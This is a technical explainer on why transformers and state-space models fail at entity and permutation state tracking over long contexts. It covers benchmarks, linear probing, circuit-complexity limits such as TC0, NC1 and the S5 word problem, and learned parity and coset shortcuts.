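# How entity and state tracking break down over long contexts in transformers and state-space models

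## What state tracking is, and how an internal failure could come before a wrong answer

State tracking is the task of working out the current condition of something from a starting condition and a sequence of updates. Everyday examples include tracking which item sits in which slot after a series of moves, what a field contains after many edits, and where a participant stands at the end of a long log. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) lists several of these. A language model usually reads each event correctly, but combining the events is hard because the state after any event depends on all the events before it.

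Accuracy at this task falls as texts grow longer, including in recent models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a benchmark that sorts problems by the kind of update. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well when each update set a variable to a stated value. When updates added to a variable's old value or swapped two variables, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On another benchmark, *LEAPS* (2026), recall held roughly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens while state tracking declined smoothly.

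These scores don't show what caused the wrong answers. The model's internal record of the state may have decayed before the answers went wrong. Or the record may have survived, and the failure may have been in the readout, the last part of the computation, which turns internal information into an answer.

### Three objects and three swaps

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) defines state tracking with a finite set of states and a transition rule $\mathcal{T}$. Each input $x_t$ turns the old state into a new one, $g_t = \mathcal{T}(g_{t-1}, x_t)$, and the model must keep track of $g_t$ at every step. The paper's smallest example in which order matters has three objects. Suppose A, B and C start in positions 1, 2 and 3, and (12) means "exchange the objects in positions 1 and 2". The sequence (12), (23), (12) then changes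 the order from ABC to BAC, then BCA, then CBA.

| Update | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | B | C |
| (12) | B | A | C |
| (23) | B | C | A |
| (12) | C | B | A |

The net effect is to swap positions 1 and 3. The same three swaps in the order (12), (12), (23) would give A, C, B instead, so counting the swaps isn't enough to determine the final order. Three objects have six possible arrangements, and the shuffles between them form a group called $S_3$. Five objects have 120 arrangements, and their shuffles form the group $S_5$. Computing the net effect of a sequence of shuffles is called the word problem of the group.

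*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) describes such puzzles in words, with three people swapping the items they hold. GPT-3.5 chose the right item out of three every time when there were no swaps, 62% of the time after one swap and 45% after two. Some later models can handle far longer sequences. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Three models solved all five by written reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one.

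### How two architectures could hold the state

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a vector of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and passes these vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's vector take in information from all earlier tokens. Because the earlier tokens stay available, a transformer could wait until a question arrives and only then combine the swaps. It could also keep a running state, a representation of the current arrangement that it updates after each swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that with a running state, a long enough sequence of updates uses up the layers. Each state depends on the one before it, and information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so each new state must sit in a higher layer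 than the last. For some update rules, a layer can combine many updates at once, though there are proven limits on how far this goes. A model can also avoid running out of layers by writing its intermediate states out as text, since each written state re-enters at the bottom of the stack.

A state-space model keeps no store of earlier tokens. It carries a memory of fixed size, its hidden state, and changes it with every token:

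$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

For a given token, the new memory is a fixed linear map of the old one plus a constant, which makes this an affine recurrence. To track the three objects, let $h$ list them by position, let $A$ for the token (12) be the matrix that exchanges the first two entries, and set $b$ to zero. The memory then holds the current arrangement after any number of swaps, without needing more layers. But Mamba, a widely used state-space model, allows only diagonal matrices for $A$, which rescale entries but cannot exchange them. A learned update is also only approximately right, and small errors can accumulate because the model reuses its memory at every step.

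### Tokens, updates and entities

A longer text usually has more tokens, more updates and more entities whose states the model must hold at once. When an experiment plots accuracy against length alone, all three change together.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested finding a record separately from tracking changes across records. Jev is a commercial model that picks one of several supplied options in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. It found and selected individual records without error in contexts of up to 20,000 tokens. It made errors when asked which projects a user belonged to after several entries recorded the user joining and leaving projects. Accuracy dropped from the second update on, and with sixteen updates it was between 53% and 80%, depending on context length.

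The number of updates was not enough to explain this either; the errors came from having many updates among similar records. When Yang and colleagues deleted the other users' entries, Jev combined all sixteen updates correctly every time. They then kept the full length, moved the target user's entries into one block at the end, and filled the rest with either other users' records or essay text. Accuracy at sixteen updates was 64% with the records and 99% with the essay text.

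*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) supports the same reading for a simpler task, looking up which entities a text has paired. Padding the text with sentences that contained no entities changed the models' behaviour only slightly, while adding entities changed it a good deal. However, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning problems fell even when the added material was only blank space, and fell by a similar amount when a mask kept the model from attending to the irrelevant tokens. A decline with length therefore can't be attributed to state tracking without a control for each of the three quantities.

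### Reading the state from the activations

The activations of a model are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the vector $h_k$ at layer $k$ and compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

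a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model untouched, and Alain and Bengio liken the probe to a thermometer. For the three objects there would be six labels, one for each arrangement. If the probe beats one in six on fresh sequences, the arrangement is decodable at that layer and position.

High probe accuracy means that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activations. Low accuracy means either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. But a more powerful probe may infer features that the network itself does not use, according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

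A probe's accuracy also depends on the choice of labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes that labeled each square "black" or "white" reached 62–75% accuracy. Probes on the same network that used "mine" or "yours", meaning the player to move or the opponent, reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the first set of labels might have concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

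If an experimenter lengthens the sequence of updates and tracks both the probe and the answers, there are four possible findings. Published experiments include a possible example of each.

A model's internal state may degrade before its answers go wrong. In the recurrent models that Chung and colleagues studied, the hidden states for different arrangements blur together as the sequence gets longer, and the point where this blurring passes a threshold predicts the length at which answers fail.

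A model's internal state tracking and its answers may fail together. Zhang and Li (*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, 2026) trained transformers on group products. Past the length the models could handle exactly, the models' answers still identified a class of possible states but not the correct state within it. Probes of the hidden states could not recover the correct state either.

The correct state may still be readable from a model's activations when its answer is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked only at trials on which a small language model had picked the wrong value from its context. A linear probe recovered the right value on 74% of these trials, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

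A model may instead keep no running state that could degrade. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, asked models what one of seven boxes contained after a series of operations. Just before the answer, probes could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

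### What it can mean for the state to fail first

All four findings have to respect one constraint. Write $V$ for the correct answer, $H$ for the activations that feed the model's answer, and $Y = r(H)$ for the answer itself, where $r$ is the readout. The readout is itself one way of decoding $V$ from $H$. The best possible decoder of $H$ must then be right at least as often as the model is. Information theory has the same result as the data processing inequality,

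$$I(V;Y) \le I(V;H),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. Karim and colleagues call the left side the used information and the right side the available information. Where the readout is linear, as in the last layer of the classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, even a linear probe suffices: it could copy the output weights.

So as long as the outputs are correct, the activations that feed them must still contain the answer. A claim that the internal state fails first must mean that the margin between states shrinks before accuracy drops, that the probe is weaker than the model's own readout, or that the probe is applied to a different layer or position from the one that feeds the output.

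An example with two states shows how a margin can shrink unnoticed. Suppose the model represents the states as +1 and −1 along some direction, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added, and the sign of the noisy value determines the decision. The decision is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Distance between the states, in standard deviations | Correct decisions |
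|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% |

Halving the separation once lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and halving it again lowers accuracy by nearly fourteen more. If every update adds independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of the number of updates. A standard deviation of 0.25 after 10 updates becomes 0.5 after 40 and 1 after 160. Measuring the separation would reveal the problem long before counting wrong answers would.

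Real models show something similar. Yang and colleagues found that Jev gave the right option an average probability of 0.93 in the settings with two or more updates where it still made no mistakes. By sixteen updates, the average probability of the right option was about 0.5. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that in one kind of looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, confidence in the intermediate states decays along the chain. The Jev figures are output probabilities, though, which anyone who receives the answers can read, so a margin that shrinks before accuracy falls may still be visible in the output.

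A weak probe can make a model appear to fail early when it hasn't. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Computation can make information usable without adding any, and a network's layers routinely do this. In an image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined, the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A probe on a middle layer may therefore be less accurate than the model's answers simply because later layers have not yet made the information usable.

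Researchers often fit a probe on short sequences and apply it to long ones, where it may fail even if the model still holds the information. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes for detecting misuse carried over badly from short inputs to long ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and found that they failed on unfamiliar kinds of data. New probes fitted to that data worked, so the information was still present but related differently to the activations. Success across lengths is more informative than failure. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) fitted probes on bracket sequences of length 10 to 40 and could still read all five unclosed brackets from its best model at length 2,560. If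 those probes had failed, only refitting them at the longer length could have shown whether the model had lost the information or the probes could no longer read it.

The layer and position of the probe matter in different ways for the two architectures. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in small models trained on $S_3$, the state was barely readable in Mamba's early layers and almost perfectly readable in its last, while in a transformer it built up gradually with depth. Position makes a larger difference. In a pure state-space model, earlier tokens can affect later outputs only through the memory, taken over all layers. Because swaps are reversible, someone with the whole memory after swap 50 could run the model on fifty more random swaps, take its answer and undo those swaps to get the arrangement at swap 50. If the answers at swap 100 are right 95% of the time, the arrangement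 at swap 50 can be recovered from the memory at least 95% of the time. This guarantee does not hold for the vector at any one token in a transformer, because the final position can attend directly to the original swaps. The final answer can therefore be right even if the arrangement is unreadable after swap 50 or was never represented there.

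## Composing permutations: what a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer that doesn't combine swaps until the question arrives has only a fixed number of layers in which to combine them. Whether those layers can be enough for texts of any length depends on the kind of shuffle. The standard hard case is the word problem for $S_5$, which is to find the net result of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that this problem arises easily in ordinary material, such as descriptions of five people trading coins in pairs or programs that swap the entries of a list. It also arises in chess. If a record gives only the source and target square of each move, a fixed sequence of twelve moves can exchange two pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged, so following such a record is at least as hard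 as following shuffles of five objects.

Many experiments instead use $A_5$, the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. It is as hard as $S_5$ and half the size.

### Two classes of circuit

The proofs about these problems treat a neural network as a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, or how many steps must happen in sequence.

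TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The circuit for a longer input may have more gates, but not more layers. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, add long lists of numbers and multiply them.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

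Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, connected NC¹ to five objects. He proved that a program that remembers only one of five states at a time can carry out any NC¹ computation in polynomially many steps, which refuted an earlier conjecture. The steps can be shuffles, and the central trick computes "x and y" with four of them. Choose two shuffles $\sigma$ and $\tau$, and follow the recipe

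$$\sigma,\ \tau,\ \sigma^{-1},\ \tau^{-1},$$

but skip $\sigma$ and its inverse if $x = 0$, and skip $\tau$ and its inverse if $y = 0$. If either bit is 0, the remaining two shuffles cancel and nothing moves. If both bits are 1, and the order of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ matters, the objects end up rearranged.

In a circuit, gates feed other gates, so the result of one recipe must be usable as $\sigma$ in the next. This works at every level with five objects. Let $\sigma$ be the cycle (12345), which sends position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, with 5 going back to 1, and let $\tau$ be (13542). The recipe then produces (13254), which is also a cycle through all five positions. Each level of gates multiplies the number of shuffles by four, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ shuffles.

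A method for computing the net effect of shuffles in constant depth could therefore evaluate every NC¹ circuit in constant depth. In complexity theory terms, the word problem of $S_5$ is NC¹-complete. The same is true of every finite non-solvable group (non-solvability is explained below).

### Why transformers, S4 and Mamba fall within TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved in 2023 that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. A state-space model looks different, because its memory passes through one update per token and the chain of updates is as long as the text. Merrill and colleagues showed that this chain can be flattened. Starting from an empty memory, the recurrence $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$ unrolls into a sum:

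$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{j+1})\; b(x_j)$$

A constant-depth circuit can add up the terms, but it must also compute the products of matrices. In S4, an early state-space model (unrelated to the group $S_4$), every token uses the same matrix, so the product is a power of that matrix, which TC⁰ circuits can compute. In Mamba, the matrices differ from token to token but are diagonal, so each diagonal entry of the product is a product of ordinary numbers, which is also in TC⁰. Stacking a fixed number of such layers keeps the depth constant. The argument does not extend to arbitrary matrices, because matrices that exchange entries can encode the shuffles.

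The proof assumes that the number of bits per activation grows at most logarithmically with text length. It also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still treats as a conjecture in November 2026. If both assumptions hold, no transformer, S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can compute the exact state of five shuffled objects at every text length.

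For any one model, this means that some sequence must produce a wrong answer, but its length could be fifty or fifty billion. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* acknowledges that a mistake on a short sequence needs another explanation, and its tests include a clear case. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right state after two shuffles of five items in 3 of 100 trials. It typically copied the second shuffle as the new state. Five items allow at most 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and a fixed table could hold the answer to each, so the circuit limit cannot explain these errors.

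### How many layers trained models need

Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction by training small models on three groups of 60 elements that differ only in the structure of their multiplication: addition modulo 60 ($\mathbb{Z}_{60}$), where order doesn't matter; $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, where order matters but the group is solvable; and $A_5$. The models had to output the running product at every position. For each sequence length, they looked for the fewest layers a model needed to get more than 90% of test sequences right.

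An ordinary recurrent neural network, which applies a nonlinear function to its memory at every step, needed only one layer for all three groups at every length tested. So did input-dependent S4 (IDS4), a variant built for the experiments in which each token determines a full transition matrix. On the two groups where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

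The theory predicts the result on $A_5$ but not the one on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, since constant-depth circuits exist for that group. Either these architectures cannot express everything in TC⁰, or they can express a constant-depth solution but training doesn't find it. Later work found cases of both.

### Why three and four objects escape

A group is solvable if it can be split in stages into groups in which order doesn't matter. The group of permutations of three objects takes two stages. Every arrangement of A, B and C is a rotation of either ABC or its mirror image, so a tracker can store an orientation (+1 or −1) and a rotation (0, 1 or 2). A swap flips the orientation. A rotation adds to or subtracts from the stored rotation, depending on the current orientation. The tracker can therefore find the orientation at each point by counting flips modulo 2, then find the rotation by adding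 up the signed rotations modulo 3. A circuit can do each of these calculations in constant depth, however long the sequence.

Barrington's recipe also shows this difference. With three objects, applying $\sigma, \tau, \sigma^{-1}, \tau^{-1}$ in order always produces a rotation or the identity. Rotations of three objects commute, so a second level of gates produces only the identity. With four objects, this happens at the third level. With five, every level can still produce other permutations, which is why $S_5$ and $A_5$ are non-solvable.

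In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) studied state-space models whose transition matrices are diagonal and depend on the input, with complex numbers allowed on the diagonal. They proved, without relying on any conjecture about circuits, that $k$ such layers at finite precision can track a group at every length if and only if the group splits into at most $k$ commuting stages. One layer can therefore handle addition modulo 60, two can handle $S_3$ and three can handle $S_4$, but no number of layers can handle $S_5$.

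For $S_3$, they wrote down an explicit two-layer solution. The first layer multiplies its memory by −1 at each swap. The second multiplies its memory by $e^{2\pi i/3}$ or $e^{-2\pi i/3}$ for a rotation, and the first layer determines the sign of the exponent. But their two-layer models did not learn this solution in ordinary training. After training on sequences of up to 60 elements, none of the diagonal models kept 90% accuracy at length 100 on $S_3$ or on $A_4$, the even shuffles of four objects. When training started from weights close to the written solution, the model learned the task and generalized to at least four times the training length.

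What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute depends on its numerical precision. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that an idealized transformer, which attends equally to all the positions with the top score, can solve the word problem of every solvable group if its precision grows logarithmically with input length. Under one standard model of its arithmetic, a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and a fixed number of bits can track only variables that never change after they are first written.

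An architecture's failure on $A_5$ in practice does not show that it cannot solve the task, either. In the experiments of Shakerinava and colleagues, even the ordinary recurrent network, which no such theorem limits, failed to generalize on $A_5$ beyond its training lengths.

### More depth and written steps

A 40-layer transformer that updates a running state one event at a time runs out of layers after at most 40 updates, according to the depth argument of Mozer and colleagues.

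Shuffles can be combined in fewer sequential steps, because they can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. A model can merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so sixty-four swaps take six rounds of merging and a thousand take ten. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough to track any finite set of states over $n$ updates, though they add that the proof concerns whether a solution exists, not whether a model can learn it. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer model could in principle merge about a million shuffles, which is another reason not to attribute a failure at a few dozen swaps to the circuit limit.

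A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights. According to Mozer and colleagues, the problem remains for any fixed number of loops, because each state must still be computed at a greater depth than the one before it.

A model can also fail before it runs out of layers if it resolves an ambiguity in too late a layer. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which a man with a fishing pole drives to "the bank". If the river sense becomes clear only in the sixth block of layers, the first five blocks at later words cannot use it, and the model may go on to say that the bank probably has a cash machine. A probe can then find the right interpretation in the activations even though the model answers incorrectly.

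Writing out intermediate states avoids both problems, because the model reads each written state back in at the bottom layer. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites a proof that a transformer can solve the $S_5$ word problem if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length. In the paper's tests, written steps raised Qwen3.8-27B from 3 to 96 correct out of 100 on two shuffles. It was right on every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 shuffles and gave the correct final state on 24 of 25 sequences of 64. At 256 shuffles, it got the whole series of states right in only one of four attempts. Written steps also use many tokens. On the room-swap documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000.

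The same paper also reports a test in which the language model only listed the swaps and a small program multiplied them using a table. All seven models tested this way at three lengths solved every document, including those with 1,000 swaps.

### Changing the recurrence

A state-space model can also overcome this limit by using richer transition matrices. Mamba's are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so an update can shrink a stored number but cannot change its sign. This prevents the model from solving even parity, the task of tracking a light switch that each token may flip. Allowing entries of −1 solves parity, and allowing complex entries, which rotate a pair of numbers in a plane, makes it possible to count modulo any number.

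Diagonal matrices commute whatever numbers they contain. The added constant $b(x_t)$ does let a single diagonal layer perform some order-dependent updates, such as overwriting a stored value. But by the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, one such layer at finite precision still cannot track any group in which order matters, and shuffles of three or more objects form such groups. One cheap way to mix the entries is a reflection:

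$$A = I - \beta\, k k^{\top}$$

Here $k$ is a vector of length 1 that the token determines, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the update acts along it. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, this gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the matrix that swaps the first two of three objects. If $\beta$ cannot exceed 1, the update can erase the part of the memory along $k$ but cannot flip it, and the swap is impossible.

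DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet use updates of this form. DeltaProduct multiplies several reflections for each token, which helps when a single token stands for a complicated shuffle, since any shuffle of five objects takes at most four swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 can express every state-tracking problem with finitely many states, including $S_5$. With $\beta$ capped at 1, it can express all problems in which updates assign fixed values, and a few harder ones, including parity. An earlier theorem had ruled out parity for models with non-negative transition values, but that theorem assumed exact arithmetic, and the new construction uses rounding.

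A single layer with a nonlinear recurrence, such as $h_t = \mathrm{sgn}(A h_{t-1} + B x_t)$, can also simulate any finite set of states. But it trains more slowly, because nonlinear updates generally have to run in sequence, while linear updates can be merged pairwise in parallel, like shuffles. *M²RNN* (2026) still proposes a nonlinear recurrent language model, partly motivated by the $S_5$ limit.

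### Where Mamba-3 and its rivals stand

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced complex-valued transitions to the Mamba family. The model scored 100% on parity, where Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, and 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets (rescaled accuracies). The paper uses "state tracking" mainly to mean problems on solvable groups, and it does not test $S_5$.

Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, trained models on sequences of up to 64 swaps of neighbouring objects. They also built a version of Mamba-3 with a reflection added to its update. Guessing at random among the 60 arrangements possible after a known number of swaps gives 1.7% accuracy.

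| Model | Final state correct after 64 swaps | After 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, 1 block | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Mamba-3, 2 blocks | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Mamba-3, 4 blocks | 52.9% | 2.3% |
| Mamba-3 with reflection, 1 block | 100% | 99.6% |
| DeltaProduct, 4 reflections, 1 layer | 100% | 99.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2, 1 layer | 100% | 100% |
| Input-dependent S4, 1 layer | 100% | 100% |

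Adding blocks improved plain Mamba-3's accuracy somewhat at the training length, but hardly at all at twice that length. The models with mixing updates succeeded with a single layer, although their accuracy also fell or varied between runs on longer sequences.

Models did not reliably do well on tasks they could express. Gated DeltaNet scored 84% on addition modulo 5, which one block of Mamba-3 solved almost perfectly. Input-dependent S4 was perfect on the swaps in the table, but in a shell game where it had to infer the swaps from the moving positions of five cups, it found the ball 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

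Language models can also fail to learn state tracking that their layers can represent. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) combines attention with recurrent layers on the grounds that the combination can represent both state tracking and recall. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained small hybrids with $\beta$ up to 2 directly on state tracking, and they learned it in its general form. But a 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid, pretrained on ordinary text, scored at chance on the benchmark's hardest level at every length.

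### The limit applies to the probe as well

A linear probe for the arrangement of five objects multiplies the activations by a matrix and picks the largest of 120 scores. A TC⁰ circuit can do both, so if a transformer or Mamba model with fixed depth falls within TC⁰, the same model with a probe attached does too. A probe that identified the right arrangement for every sequence at every length would solve the $S_5$ word problem in constant depth, which is impossible if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The same limit applies to a small neural network used as a probe and to a probe that reads all layers at once.

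For these models and this task, therefore, both correct answers and a decodable exact state must eventually fail as length increases. Over a finite range of lengths, either may outlast the other, subject to the constraint from the previous section that correct answers require a decodable state in the activations that feed them.

Fitting a new probe at each length does not avoid this, but the argument then requires the stronger assumption that constant-depth circuits cannot solve the problem even when designed separately for each length. This is because the probe's weights may differ between lengths without following a common rule. Complexity theorists generally believe this stronger assumption too.

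Nor is the limit only about a few freak sequences. Suppose a fixed-depth model, with or without a probe, were right on 90% of random sequences of shuffles at every length. Take any hard sequence $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$, draw random shuffles $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and replace the sequence with

$$g_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n.$$

The inner random shuffles cancel, so the product is the original answer followed by $r_n$, which is easy to undo. Each new sequence is completely random, so the model gets it right with 90% probability. A majority vote over many randomized versions of the hard sequence therefore gives the right answer almost every time. Randomizing and voting take only constant depth, which leads to the same contradiction, again under the stronger assumption. So average accuracy on random shuffles can't stay high at every length either.

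The two architectures fail here for different reasons. In a transformer, the original swaps are still in the context, and a decoder with enough computing power could work out the arrangement from them, but the transformer doesn't have enough computation to do this itself. In a diagonal state-space model, the memory itself lacks the necessary information. The theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues allows any function as the decoder, so at finite precision no probe can recover the exact $S_5$ state from the memory at every length.

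Even if a transformer cannot track the full arrangement of five objects, it could still track whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, since this only requires counting, which constant-depth circuits can do. Knowing this halves the 120 possible arrangements to 60, and a probe could in principle read it from a transformer at any length. But Merrill and colleagues point out that working out where a single ball ends up, for every possible series of swaps, already requires solving the full problem. The limit does not apply to three or four objects, so errors there must come from a weaker form of the architecture or from what the model learned in training.

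## What transformers still track after their exact answers stop

Transformers that can no longer give the exact arrangement of shuffled objects often still give its parity, meaning whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) observed this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a study of how transformers compose permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, for three objects and for five, and trained language models to give the arrangement after every shuffle. Their standard model was Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers.

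### Two learned ways of composing shuffles

Li and colleagues listed several methods a transformer could use to track the arrangement and worked out what probes and interventions should show for each. They found no evidence that models apply one shuffle per layer or use the constant-depth solution that exists for three objects. Their models consistently behaved in line with one of two other methods.

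In the associative method, each layer merges neighbouring segments. If $a_t$ is the shuffle at position $t$, the vector at that position after layer $l$ holds the net effect of the latest $2^l$ shuffles:

$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

A transformer with seven layers can track 100 shuffles. At each position, it computes the arrangement afresh from segments of the sequence instead of passing a running state from one shuffle to the next.

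In the parity-first method, early layers count the odd shuffles to get the parity of the result, and later layers work out the rest by merging segments.

In both kinds of model, the sequence length over which linear probes could read the arrangement grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-first models, probes could read parity in early layers, well before the arrangement. With three objects, a probe for the arrangement put about a third of its probability on the right answer from around the second layer, which is what parity alone allows. But in associative models, probes could read parity only at the last layer, and in some models not even there. Those models gave correct arrangements, which determine the parity, so they had parity information that the probe didn't detect.

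To find out which activations affected the answer, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle of a sequence and ran the model on the result. They then replaced the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the original run. In associative models, the number of positions they had to replace to restore the original answer grew exponentially with depth, because merging had carried the effect of the first shuffle further along the sequence. Parity-first models showed the same pattern when the change did not affect the final parity. When the change flipped the parity, replacing the vectors for only part of the sequence after about layers 3 to 5 left the answer with the wrong parity, because later positions had already computed it from the altered sequence.

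Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues measured the length at which accuracy dropped below 98%. This length was the same for parity and for the arrangement in associative models, but it was longer for parity in parity-first models. The associative models generally did better on long sequences.

The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Architecture and pretraining also mattered, though model size had little effect. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative method, but they learned the parity-first method if Li and colleagues had trained them to predict parity beforehand.

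### Classes of arrangements

Zhang and Li showed that parity is one case of a more general pattern. Four objects have 24 arrangements, 12 even and 12 odd. A model that identifies only the parity and guesses among the 12 arrangements with that parity is right 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing among all 24.

The even shuffles form a subgroup, a set of shuffles closed under combining and undoing. Any subgroup $H$ divides the arrangements into classes of equal size, called cosets. Two arrangements are in the same coset if adding a shuffle from $H$ at the start of the sequence turns one into the other. The even shuffles give two cosets, the even arrangements and the odd arrangements.

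The parity of a combined shuffle depends only on the parities of its parts. When classes combine in this way, they form a group called a quotient, and the subgroup that defines them is called normal. $S_4$, the group of shuffles of four objects, also has a finer quotient with six classes of four shuffles each. There are three ways to divide four objects into two pairs, and each class corresponds to one way of permuting these three pairings.

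The abelianization of a group is its most detailed quotient in which the order of combining elements never matters. For $S_4$, it is parity. Order does matter in the six-class quotient, whose classes combine like shuffles of three objects. For $A_4$, the group of 12 even shuffles of four objects, the abelianization has three classes of four shuffles each.

If a model identifies the abelianization class but can't tell the $f$ members of that class apart, its exact accuracy should be its class accuracy divided by $f$. To test this, Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about 3 million parameters on random sequences of 100 group elements, with the correct state as the target at every position. Each standard run used about 19 million sequences. The table gives exact accuracy among answers in the right class at positions 17 to 100.

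| Group | States | Classes | States per class | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3$ | 6 | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| $A_4$ | 12 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3), a group of matrices | 24 | 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| $S_4$ | 24 | 2 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 2 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $A_5$ | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

One model trained on $A_4$ gave the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. Its output probabilities within the class differed from an even split by about 0.0002 bits on average. The same architecture gave the exact state 99.26% of the time on addition modulo 8, where order doesn't matter and every class has a single member, so sequence length alone doesn't explain the errors on $A_4$.

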